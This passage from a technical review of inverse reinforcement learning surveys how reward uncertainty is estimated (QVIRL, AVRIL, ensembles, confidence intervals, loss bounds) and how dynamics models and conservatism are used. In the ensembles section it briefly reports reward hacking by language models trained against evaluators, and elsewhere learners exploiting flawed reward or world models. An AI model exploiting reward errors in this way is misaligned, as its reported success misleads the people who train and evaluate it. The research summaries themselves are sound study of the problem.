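The posterior rarely has a closed form, so the original algorithm (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through reward functions that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. At every step the algorithm proposes a new reward, solves the whole planning problem to find Q*, computes the likelihood, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Chan and van der Schaar point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that training a neural network to represent Q* can take hours, and that the walk would have to repeat this thousands of times.

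One option is to look only for the most probable reward instead of a distribution over rewards, as Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) did in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*. Under a flat prior, this is an easy optimisation problem even with unknown dynamics, but a single reward doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Another option is to also ask people which of two demonstrations is better, as in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019). The likelihood then needs no planning, and a laptop can sample tens of thousands of rewards in minutes.

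Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept ordinary demonstrations and reversed the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a Q-function and computes the reward from it with the inverse Bellman equation. The Q-function gives the likelihood and the reward gives the prior probability, so no step requires planning. Because the calculation is differentiable, the sampler can use gradients to make long moves it is still likely to accept. It remains slow in problems with many dimensions.

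### AVRIL and its error bars

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), was the first to do this for IRL. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each state-action pair, giving a distribution q, and another outputs a single Q-function. Training maximises

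Σ [ log π_Q(a|s) − KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)) ]

over the recorded transitions. The first term rewards correct predictions of the expert's choices. The second penalises distance from the prior, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures. The third term ties the two networks together, because it is high when the reward implied by Q is probable under q.

AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics in intensive-care records at least as accurately as the imitation methods it was compared with. On a small grid, its uncertainty about the reward appeared higher in places the expert had visited less, as it should.

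Later tests showed that the size of AVRIL's error bars was unreliable. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran AVRIL on a nine-state grid and compared the results with ValueWalk's samples. With λ at 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 made nearly all the error bars vanish, and lowering it to 0.1 returned roughly the prior. The AVRIL paper gives no rule for choosing λ. AVRIL also ties the reward to a single Q-function, which leaves out the uncertainty about Q. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried the same variational approach to decide which demonstrations to request, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for that purpose, and used MCMC instead.

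### Q-based Variational IRL

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues proposed a replacement in August 2026, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which puts the distribution on Q. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean μ_Q, a standard deviation σ_Q and a short vector e. A kernel function k converts the distance between two such vectors into a correlation, which makes all the Q-values jointly Gaussian:

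Cov(Q(s,a), Q(s′,a′)) = σ_Q(s,a) σ_Q(s′,a′) k(e(s,a), e(s′,a′))

The reward follows from the inverse Bellman equation, with V(s′) now the largest Q-value in state s′. The maximum of several Gaussians is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL therefore uses an approximation from 1961, which finds the mean and variance of the larger of two Q-values, treats the result as Gaussian, and compares it with the next. The reward then has mean and variance

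μ_R(s,a) = μ_Q(s,a) − γ E[μ_V(s′)]

σ_R²(s,a) = σ_Q²(s,a) − 2γ E[Cov(Q(s,a), V(s′))] + γ² E[Cov(V(s′), V(s″))]

where s′ and s″ are independent draws from P(·|s,a).

The covariances strongly affect the reward's uncertainty. Suppose an action has only one possible next state, γ is 0.9, and Q(s,a) and V(s′) each have a standard deviation of 2. If they are uncorrelated, the reward has a standard deviation of 2.69. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.63, because the two values mostly vary together and most of that variation cancels in the subtraction.

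Training minimises

−Σ log p(a|s) + KL(q_R ‖ p(r))

where q_R is the reward distribution just derived. To find p(a|s), the method has to average the expert's choice probabilities over the uncertain Q-values. It approximates this average by dividing each gap between mean Q-values by √(1 + 3β²v/π²), where v is the variance of the gap. At the bend, with β equal to 1, a known Q gap of 2.197 predicts slowing down 90% of the time. If the gap has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3, the prediction falls to 76%.

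Computing an expectation over next states requires the dynamics. The gridworld experiments use the true transition probabilities. In continuous environments, QVIRL by default uses the one next state recorded after each action, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic, but it can also use a learned model. In each case it assumes the dynamics are correct, so σ_R does not include uncertainty from errors in the transition probabilities. With only ten visits to the bend, a single slip moved the estimated reward gap by 9, yet QVIRL's error bar would be much the same with or without the slip.

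Bajgar and colleagues tested the error bars on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. For AVRIL, they chose the λ that brought it closest to the reference on ten other grids.

| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside 90% interval | Return of the learned policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
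|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −22.2 |

QVIRL clearly approximates the posterior well. The test is weaker evidence about whether its intervals can be trusted off the expert's path, because the experimenters drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian that served as the prior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and in the other states an interval taken from the prior would already have contained the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL was also given the correct β and dynamics.

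In continuous environments, nobody has a reference posterior to check against. There, QVIRL compares its reward distribution with the prior at the expert's transitions and, in the recommended set-up, at extra transitions from the learner or another policy. A tunable weight balances this comparison against the fit to the expert's choices, so the width of the error bars depends partly on tuning. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 19.7 and 701, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. These scores show that QVIRL can learn from raw pixels but don't test its error bars.

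Accounting for uncertainty about the reward can change a learner's decision. In a small example, the learner can reach a goal through a tile of unknown reward or take a longer way round. Using the mean reward, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the learner subtracts two standard deviations from the reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour. On the 100 random grids, being cautious helped much less. Training QVIRL's policy for the worst 10% of rewards in its own posterior raised its average return over the worst 10% in ValueWalk's posterior only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. It also lowered the policy's true return from 70.8 to 66.9. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean.

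### Ensembles of reward models

It takes less compute to train several reward models with different random seeds and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Imitation learning methods have used a related signal for some time. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a method that trains several cloned policies on the expert's data, then gives the learner a reward of +1 where their variance is low and −1 where it is high.

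Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share. If each member's error is b + u, where b is common to all members and u is independent for each, disagreement measures only u. When the standard deviation is 1 for b and 0.5 for u, the members differ by about 0.5, but the average of five members has a typical error of 1.02. A hundred members would reduce this only to 1.00. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction for groups of AI judges, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n, while shared mistakes remain.

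Experiments with language models show that shared errors are common. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they still missed some exploits because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators eventually lost accuracy on school mathematics problems while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

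These reward models learned from preferences or judgments, but in IRL, ensemble members can agree for a further reason. Many rewards are compatible with the demonstrations, and members that all use IQ-Learn's squared penalty will tend towards the same one, so their agreement doesn't measure the ambiguity. The ensemble's spread will reflect that ambiguity only if the members use different penalties or priors, and will reflect sampling error only if each member trains on its own random resample of the demonstrations. Even then, members with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same way off the expert's path, and the analyst has no recorded rewards to check them against. An analyst can at least check an ensemble of dynamics models against recorded next states.

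### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Flexible IRL methods have mostly lacked such intervals, because regularised machine-learning estimates carry a bias that does not shrink fast enough. Van der Laan and colleagues remove most of it with a correction. To estimate the value of a fixed policy π, they first estimate the expert's policy π_E, use r = log π_E as the reward, and fit the ordinary Q-function and value function of π under that reward. The estimate is the average of V(s₀) plus the average, over recorded transitions, of

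d(s,a) [r(s,a) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)] + ρ(s) [π(a|s)/π_E(a|s) − 1]

Here ρ(s) measures how often π visits state s, with later visits discounted, relative to how often s appears in the data, and d(s,a) is ρ(s) π(a|s)/π_E(a|s). The first bracket corrects errors in the fitted Q-function, and the second corrects errors in the estimated expert policy. The resulting interval accounts for sampling error in both the choices and the transitions.

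In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% of 300 runs. For the harder task of valuing an agent that adjusts its behaviour to the reward, coverage rose from 90.0% with 2,500 trajectories to 94.3% with 10,000.

Van der Laan and colleagues also computed intervals for rewards, using records of 731 episodes of illness among employed people. Each day, a person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The researchers set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying home and seeing a doctor at the start of an illness was −1.56, with an interval from −1.99 to −1.13. With a discount factor of 0.99, it was −0.40, with an interval from −1.29 to 0.48. Each estimate lies outside the other's interval. The intervals assume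 a given discount factor and reference reward, so they leave out the uncertainty about those choices.

The theory also requires the expert to take every action with at least some minimum probability, and the data to cover the relevant states. If π visits states that the data don't cover, ρ is infinite and no valid interval exists. An estimator fitted to a finite dataset may still return a finite ratio, and therefore an interval that looks normal. In a continuous state space, the method gives intervals for averages of the reward over many states but not for the reward at a single point.

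Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the dynamics are known. They build a confidence ellipsoid around the weights, which is narrower in directions that affect the expert's behaviour more. The method excludes directions that don't affect behaviour in any available environment, such as changes to the reward of unreachable states, so the ellipsoid gives no error bar for them. The guarantee holds only once the demonstrations give enough information about every remaining direction, and the amount required grows with the fourth power of the episode's length.

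| Method | Error in choices | Error in dynamics | Gaps in coverage | Reward ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling or QVIRL | included | left out | set by the prior | set by the prior |
| AVRIL | understated in tests | left out | depends on λ and the prior | depends on λ and the prior |
| Reward ensemble | with resampled data | with resampled data | only where members extrapolate differently | only with varied penalties or priors |
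| Van der Laan and colleagues' intervals | included | included | assumed absent | removed by convention |
| Confidence ellipsoid | included | left out | unreachable states excluded | excluded |

### Turning a reward posterior into a decision

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy needs a single number for the whole policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get one from posterior samples. For each sampled reward R_i, they compute how much the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward:

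Z_i = V*(R_i) − V^π(R_i)

They then sort the losses and report a high quantile, known in finance as the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of samples N, they move up the list to position

k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉

where α is the quantile and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the bound is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. The formula treats the samples as independent. Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so the real margin should be somewhat larger.

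Cars no longer slip on the resurfaced bend, so the better action there depends only on g, which has a posterior mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.83 under the wider prior. Slowing down incurs a loss only if g is negative. The 95% quantile of its loss is 0.28, compared with 2.43 for holding speed, so an analyst can recommend slowing down without a precise estimate of g.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grids, scaling the reward weights so that their absolute values summed to one. With a single demonstration, their 95% quantile bound averaged 0.94, and across the experiment it exceeded the true loss in 98% of cases. An older bound that uses no posterior gave 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. In a driving simulator, they used the bound to rank three policies from one demonstration of safe driving. It was 0.85 for a policy that avoided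 collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. The safe policy ranked last under a worst-case bound based only on how often each feature occurred.

The method can also expose a policy that exploits the learned reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested a policy for the Atari game Breakout that never releases the ball. The policy makes games last a long time and collects a small predicted reward at each step, so its average return under the posterior was high, but a poor lower bound on its return revealed the risk.

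A loss bound is reliable only if the posterior used to compute it is accurate. When the demonstrator acted randomly 20% of the time, Brown and Niekum's bound held for moderate values of the rationality coefficient but often fell below the true loss when the coefficient was 50, a value that treats the mistakes as deliberate. Bajgar and colleagues likewise found it safer to underestimate the expert's rationality slightly than to overestimate it. The grid tests were again favourable, since the true weights came from the same range over which the prior was uniform. The bound also depends on the choice of reward features. In the driving simulator, the reward could depend only on the car's lane and whether it had hit another car, so a policy that skidded round every bend while staying in its lane and hitting nothing would have received the same bound as one that drove smoothly in that lane.

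## Learning a dynamics model and choosing its data

QVIRL and the samplers used to check it take the transition probabilities as given. In most applications they are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them from recorded transitions.

A dynamics model has two uses in IRL. It provides E[V(s′)], the average value of the next state, for the inverse Bellman equation, and it simulates where the learner would go when the learner can't be allowed to drive. Computing a reward requires predicting only one step ahead, but the prediction must be accurate for every action whose reward the analyst wants, including actions the expert avoids. Simulating the learner requires many accurate predictions in a row. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, about 40% of simulated drives go wrong within 50 steps.

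### Two-stage fitting

The usual approach is to fit the dynamics model by maximum likelihood, then hold it fixed while learning the reward. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable. With only a few states, this amounts to counting, so 10 slips in 100 tries give an estimated slip probability of 0.1.

Counting becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a grid with N values for each of d variables has N^d states, and that the number of operations in one update of the value function is proportional to the square of the number of states. Ten variables with 20 values each give about 10¹³ states, far more than any dataset could cover.

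For continuous states, a common choice is a neural network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of the next state, such as the car's speed. Up to a constant, maximum likelihood then means minimising

Σ [ (s′ − μ(s,a))² / 2σ(s,a)² + log σ(s,a) ]

over the recorded transitions. The first term penalises misses, and the second stops the network from excusing every miss with a huge σ.

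Analysts often train several such networks from different random starting points, and sometimes on different resamples of the data. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the networks' σ² values plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks predict the car's speed after braking, each with σ = 0.5 metres per second. Their means might be 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2 in a familiar state, and 5, 7, 7, 9 and 12 in an unfamiliar one. Both sets average 8, but the standard deviation of the means is 0.14 in the familiar state and 2.4 in the unfamiliar one.

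The predicted σ mostly reflects noise in the environment, such as patches of water on the road, which more data will not remove. Disagreement between the networks' predicted means reflects a lack of data, so it is the better warning of model error, although it misses errors that all the networks share. An algorithm that avoids every state with a large σ may avoid noisy stretches of road that the model describes well. In an unfamiliar state, σ is itself an extrapolation and can be far too small.

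For the second stage, Kang describes a loop that goes back to a method the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993. In modern versions such as Offline ML-IRL, the algorithm uses reinforcement learning inside the model to find a policy for the current reward, compares that policy with the expert's choices, adjusts the reward and repeats. Even if the final policy matches the expert's choices well, the model may still be wrong, because the reward can compensate for an error in the dynamics, as it did in the yellow light example.

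### Which transitions to train on

An expert's demonstrations provide little information about the effects of actions the expert avoids, and the least about the most harmful ones. In the maximum-entropy model with two actions, the expert takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference in Q-values. With a gap of 2.2, the expert takes it on 10% of visits to the state, so collecting 100 examples would take about 1,000 visits. With a gap of 4.6, the rate falls to 1% and the same number of examples would take about 10,000 visits. With a gap of 6.9, the rate is 0.1% and they would take about 100,000.

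The same thing happens to states that a good policy avoids. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, simulated John Rust's bus-engine problem, in which a manager either pays a maintenance cost that rises with mileage or replaces the engine, which resets the mileage. Managers replace engines early, so the data contain few high-mileage buses. The table gives the maintenance rewards that a neural-network method recovered from 1,000 bus histories.

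| Mileage | Recorded cases | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.000 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.966 |
| 6 | 35 | −6 | −5.904 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.633 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.361 |

The error is close to zero at a mileage of 1 and reaches 0.64 at a mileage of 10, where there are no data. This is a mild case of reward extrapolation error because the true cost is linear, and a small network can roughly extrapolate a line. If engines began to fail at a mileage of 9, the data would not show it.

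Diverse data can fill these gaps, as the other drivers' risky attempts did at the bend. The analyst should keep two datasets, one of only the expert's choices to determine the policy and one of everyone's transitions to train the dynamics model.

The other agents can have different goals from the expert, but they need to act in the same environment. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning with a small dataset from the target environment and a much larger one from a source environment with different dynamics. The benchmark they followed has 200 source transitions for every target transition. They warn that a model fitted to the pooled data will resemble the source, because nearly all the examples come from it.

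Suppose the analyst has 100 risky tries at the wet bend from cars like the commuter's, which slip 10% of the time. The analyst then adds 20,000 tries from cars with worn tyres, which slip 30% of the time. The pooled estimate of the slip probability p is 0.299. Since the commuter's Q gap is 2.197, the estimated reward gap becomes 2.197 − 9 × 0.299 = −0.49 instead of 1.297. The standard error from the dynamics falls from 0.27 to 0.03, so the analyst would be very confident in an estimate with the wrong sign.

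Guo and colleagues handle the mismatch by giving each environment its own action encoder and sharing the rest of the network, reasoning that reaching the same next state takes a different action in each environment. Their full method, which also changes how the policy is trained, scored 44% higher on average than earlier methods when the environments differed in gravity or friction. Those experiments had the reward available, so they don't show how much a recovered reward would improve.

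A dynamics model learned from drivers on the same road can still be wrong if the log omits something that affects both their choices and the outcome. For example, if drivers with new tyres are more willing to hold speed in the wet, the recorded slip rate will be too low for a commuter with average tyres. Recording tyre wear would help more than collecting data from additional drivers.

### Why one next state is not enough

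It may seem that an analyst could skip the model and use the next state in the record, as IQ-Learn does when it computes a reward for each transition:

r̃ = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

This averages to r(s,a), so the trouble starts only when an algorithm squares it, as in IQ-Learn's penalty. The mean of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, and the only random part of r̃ is γV(s′), so

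E[r̃²] = r(s,a)² + γ² Var(V(s′))

The extra term is the double-sampling bias. At the bend, holding speed leads to a value of −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean is −1 and the variance is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9, so the bias is 0.81 × 9 = 7.29.

For example, if Q(risky) is −0.9, the true reward is −0.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = 0. A transition without a skid gives r̃ = −0.9, and one with a skid gives r̃ = 8.1. These average to the true reward of zero, but their squares average to 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 65.61 = 7.29.

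Kang points out that the bias does not shrink as the dataset grows, and that it changes the solution because it depends on Q. If a skid is worth D less than the open road, the bias at the bend is 0.0729D². Halving D from 10 to 5 cuts the bias from 7.29 to 1.82. Minimising squared sampled rewards therefore favours a Q that makes skids look less serious than they are. The bias is zero for actions with only one possible outcome.

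Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would remove the bias, because the product of the two implied rewards has mean r(s,a)². The name refers to these two samples. An offline record of continuous states almost never contains exactly the same state twice, but a dynamics model can supply as many next states as needed. Averaging V over n draws from the correct distribution leaves a bias of 7.29/n at the bend, and an exact average leaves none. Using a single random draw from the model leaves the same bias as using the record.

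A model that predicts a single next state has no variance, but it replaces the bias with a different error. Suppose a car that holds its speed ends up in the centre of the lane 90% of the time and 4 metres to one side the other 10%. The value is −10 more than 3 metres from the centre and 0 elsewhere, so the expected value is −1. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average position, 0.4 metres from the centre, where the car never ends up. The value there is 0, so the computed reward is −0.9 instead of 0.

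A Gaussian network does only a little better here. With the correct mean of 0.4 metres and standard deviation of 1.2, it puts 1.7% probability beyond 3 metres, and the reward is −0.74. An ensemble of such networks could all give nearly the same wrong answer. To remove the bias, the model has to represent the two outcomes separately, for example with a mixture of Gaussians or categories such as "skid" and "no skid".

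Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, applied the idea to Adversarial IRL. The original method scores a transition as R(s,a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s′ is the single next state observed. Zhan and colleagues replace φ(s′) with its expected value under a learned model. Their method outperformed existing ones on simulated robots with random dynamics and was competitive when the dynamics were deterministic. This is what one would expect if relying on a single sampled next state had been the problem. Kang and colleagues object that the method's objective amounts to behavioural cloning and doesn't enforce the Bellman equation. If they are right, the better scores are evidence about the learned policy but not about the learned reward.

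### GLADIUS: learning only the expected next value

The inverse Bellman equation uses the dynamics only to compute the expected value of the next state for each state-action pair. Kang and colleagues therefore train a network ζ(s,a) to predict V(s′) directly. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, E[V(s′)], and the remaining squared error is the variance of V(s′), which causes the double-sampling bias. At the bend, the best ζ for holding speed is −1 and the remaining error is 9. Subtracting γ² times this error removes the bias of 7.29.

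Their algorithm, GLADIUS, also relies on an action a_s with a known reward g(s). Its objective, averaged over the expert's transitions, is

min over Q, max over ζ: −log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a_s] { (g(s) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))² }

The logarithmic term fits Q to the expert's choices. The part in braces, which applies only when the expert took the known action, sets the level of the Q-values. GLADIUS alternates between small steps that improve ζ's predictions at all recorded pairs and small steps that improve Q. After training, it computes the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). If the dynamics are deterministic, the correction is zero and Q can be trained alone.

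On the bus-engine problem with 1,000 histories, the average error in GLADIUS's rewards was 0.52%. Rust's classical method had an error of 0.71%, even though the experimenters gave it the exact transition probabilities and the correct form of the reward. The average covers only the state-action pairs the expert visited, nearly all at low mileage, so it barely reflects the extrapolation errors in the table. IQ-Learn's error was 113%, but this is mostly due to reward ambiguity, because IQ-Learn has no action with a known reward to set the level of the others.

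GLADIUS is most useful when states have many variables that a full model would have to predict. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the bus problem, each with about 20 possible values. GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two of these variables to 11.35% with a hundred, which creates far too many states to estimate a table of transition probabilities.

The drawback is that ζ cannot generate trajectories and applies only to the Q-function it was trained with. If the city resurfaces the bend, an analyst with a full model can change p and recompute the policy, but ζ contains no separate p to change. GLADIUS also needs coverage as much as a full model does, because its convergence guarantee bounds the average error in Q over the expert's state-action pairs and does not bound the error elsewhere.

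GLADIUS is the simpler choice for an analyst who wants the reward on the recorded states and has an action with a known reward. A full dynamics model is worth the extra effort if the learner has to practise in simulation, or if the analyst wants to predict what would happen if the dynamics changed. An analyst who only wants to copy the expert under unchanged conditions may need neither, since behavioural cloning did about as well as GLADIUS on three standard control tasks.

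### Collecting new transitions

When the learner can safely act in the real environment or an accurate simulator, it can collect the missing transitions itself. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proposes two algorithms that train on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's. The learner sees good states in the expert's data, so it spends less time exploring bad ones.

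HyPE fits a Q-function to the mixture and has no dynamics model. HyPER also learns a dynamics model. In each round, it first adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the learner more clearly. It then runs the current policy in the environment and updates the model by maximum likelihood on the new transitions and the expert's. Finally, it improves the policy inside the model, starting simulated runs from states the expert visited.

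Unlike the fixed model in two-stage fitting, HyPER's model trains on data that follow the learner as the policy changes. Ren and colleagues prove that

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ (ε_π + 2√ε_M) H² + H × Reg(T)/T

Here J is total reward, H is the number of steps in an episode, ε_π and ε_M measure the average errors of the policy search and the model, and Reg(T)/T is the average error of the reward updates, which goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. If H = 100 and ε_M is one in a million, the model term alone allows a loss of 20, where total reward ranges from −100 to 100. The term is proportional to the square root of ε_M, so halving the term requires dividing ε_M by four.

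In simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than earlier methods. HyPER used 150,000 steps in the environment, compared with a million for the others. In a large maze, all earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPER beat behavioural cloning, but HyPE did so only when it could restart from the expert's states in the real environment. Even then, HyPE needed about ten times as many steps as HyPER to match cloning.

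IQ-Learn scored below cloning on some of the walking tasks and was unstable on others. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because it has to handle random transitions implicitly. The double-sampling bias would cause such problems, but they did not test for it separately. Their experiments also measured the learner's performance, which does not show whether its reward is correct, because a learner can match the expert with a reward that is wrong in states neither visits.

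Zhan and colleagues' method also gathers transitions as it trains. It refits its model to them and mixes short simulated runs with real ones when it updates the policy.

Ren and colleagues recommend HyPER when the dynamics are easy to model, especially when many tasks share them, as with a robot that does several jobs in one kitchen. HyPE suits environments that are hard to model. If a simulator can restart from any state, methods that reset the learner to the expert's states need no learned model, and drawing two next states from the same state-action pair removes the double-sampling bias. None of these methods is an option for medical records or for a commuter on a wet road, where the learner's mistakes would hurt people.

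### Planning less far ahead

A cheaper adjustment is to lower the discount factor, so that predictions about the distant future matter less. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can help even when the dynamics are known exactly. Suppose the expert's discount factor is γ₀ and the analyst uses a smaller one, γ. With N demonstrated state-action pairs, they bound the learner's loss by

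2R/(1−γ)² × √( log(|S||Π_γ|/2δ) / 2N ) + R(γ₀−γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ))

where R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that discount factor, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term is the error from having few demonstrations. It grows with γ, partly because looking further ahead makes more policies possible and so makes overfitting easier. The other term is the cost of being short-sighted, which disappears as γ approaches γ₀.

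The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90R from short-sightedness alone, when no policy can earn more than 100R. Xu and colleagues instead chose γ by cross-validation. They learned a reward from 80% of the demonstrations at each of 20 discount factors, and kept the discount factor whose policy best predicted the remaining 20%.

They tested this on four kinds of grid task with a true discount factor of 0.99. The best γ was below 0.99 for every amount of data, and cross-validation found values that did almost as well as the best. The best γ started high, because with very few demonstrations planning ahead was the only way to guess what the expert would do in unseen states. It fell sharply as data accumulated, then rose again once overfitting was less of a danger.

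These experiments counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's, which tests the policy rather than the reward. At the bend, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 while keeping the value of a skid at −10 would change the estimated reward gap from 1.297 to 1.697, with no new evidence about the commuter. A shorter horizon is therefore sensible for predicting an expert's actions from few demonstrations in a known environment, but a poor choice for interpreting the reward or using it on another road. A lower γ also reduces the weight on a learned model's predictions, but Xu and colleagues' results do not cover learned models.

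## Lowering the value of states the dynamics model predicts poorly

A learner trained inside a dynamics model searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward there, and some of that reward may come from the model's errors. Researchers call this model exploitation. Because of it, a learner trained in a fixed model to make up for missing data can perform worse than one that simply copies the expert.

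### Why model errors don't average out

Suppose a different driver likes speed and gets 0.5 more reward for holding speed at the wet bend than for slowing down. A skid is still worth −10 and the slip probability is 0.1, so the expected loss from skids when holding speed is 0.9, and slowing down is better by 0.4. The analyst has ten recorded tries at holding speed. The chance that none of them ended in a slip is 35%. If none did, the model's slip probability is zero, and a learner trained in it will hold speed. If three of the ten had ended in slips, the model's slip probability would have been too high, but the learner would still have made the better choice and slowed down.

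The overestimation grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are equally good and the model misjudges each by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the action that looks best appears on average 1.54 better than it is. With a hundred actions, the average overestimate is 2.51.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as the model and the real road do here. It proves that when the learner can choose from a large enough set of policies, nearly every inaccurate model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and models in which every policy has the same value. A reversal of any size counts, so the theorem doesn't show how much a learner will lose. The paper also defines a relaxed version of exploitability with a tolerance ε, and derives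 a planning horizon within which a learner can avoid it.

Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum and found only small differences. It suggests the differences are small because the method plans only a few steps ahead and replans after every step.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

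The usual remedy is conservatism, lowering the reward or value of state-action pairs that the data cover poorly. MILO, the imitation algorithm in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021), is an early example. It adds a penalty of H × σ(s,a) to the cost of each simulated step, where H is the episode length and σ measures how wrong the model's prediction could be. The penalty scales with H because one wrong prediction can affect every later step. In practice, MILO uses disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models as σ.

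Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the harm a wrong prediction could do. Then no policy looks better in the penalised model than it really is. The learner picks the policy that looks best, so its policy looks at least as good as the expert's. The expert's policy looks nearly as good as it really is if the data cover the expert's path, because the penalties there are small. The learner's real performance therefore can't be much worse than the expert's, however wrong the model is elsewhere. MILO's bound on the learner's extra cost reflects this:

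8H² E_expert[min(σ, 1)] + 2H √( log(2|F|/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the model's uncertainty averaged over the expert's state-action pairs. The second is the error from having only n expert samples, where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Ten tries at the bend without a slip are compatible with a slip probability of up to 0.26 at 95% confidence. The penalty of 9 × 0.26 = 2.34 is larger than the 0.5 gained by holding speed, so the learner slows down.

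MILO came close to expert performance on three of five simulated robots, using data from agents that were often less than half as good as the expert. Coverage mattered a great deal. With data from an agent about a quarter as good as the expert, MILO's score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, fell from 96% of the expert's to 1%, but its score on the four-legged Ant stayed at 99%.

The penalty's size also needs tuning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot with different penalty coefficients. At 0.5 or less, the policy earned high simulated rewards by exploiting errors in the model. At 2.0 or more, it stayed in familiar regions and became too cautious. A coefficient of 1.0 worked best.

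### CLARE puts the caution in the reward

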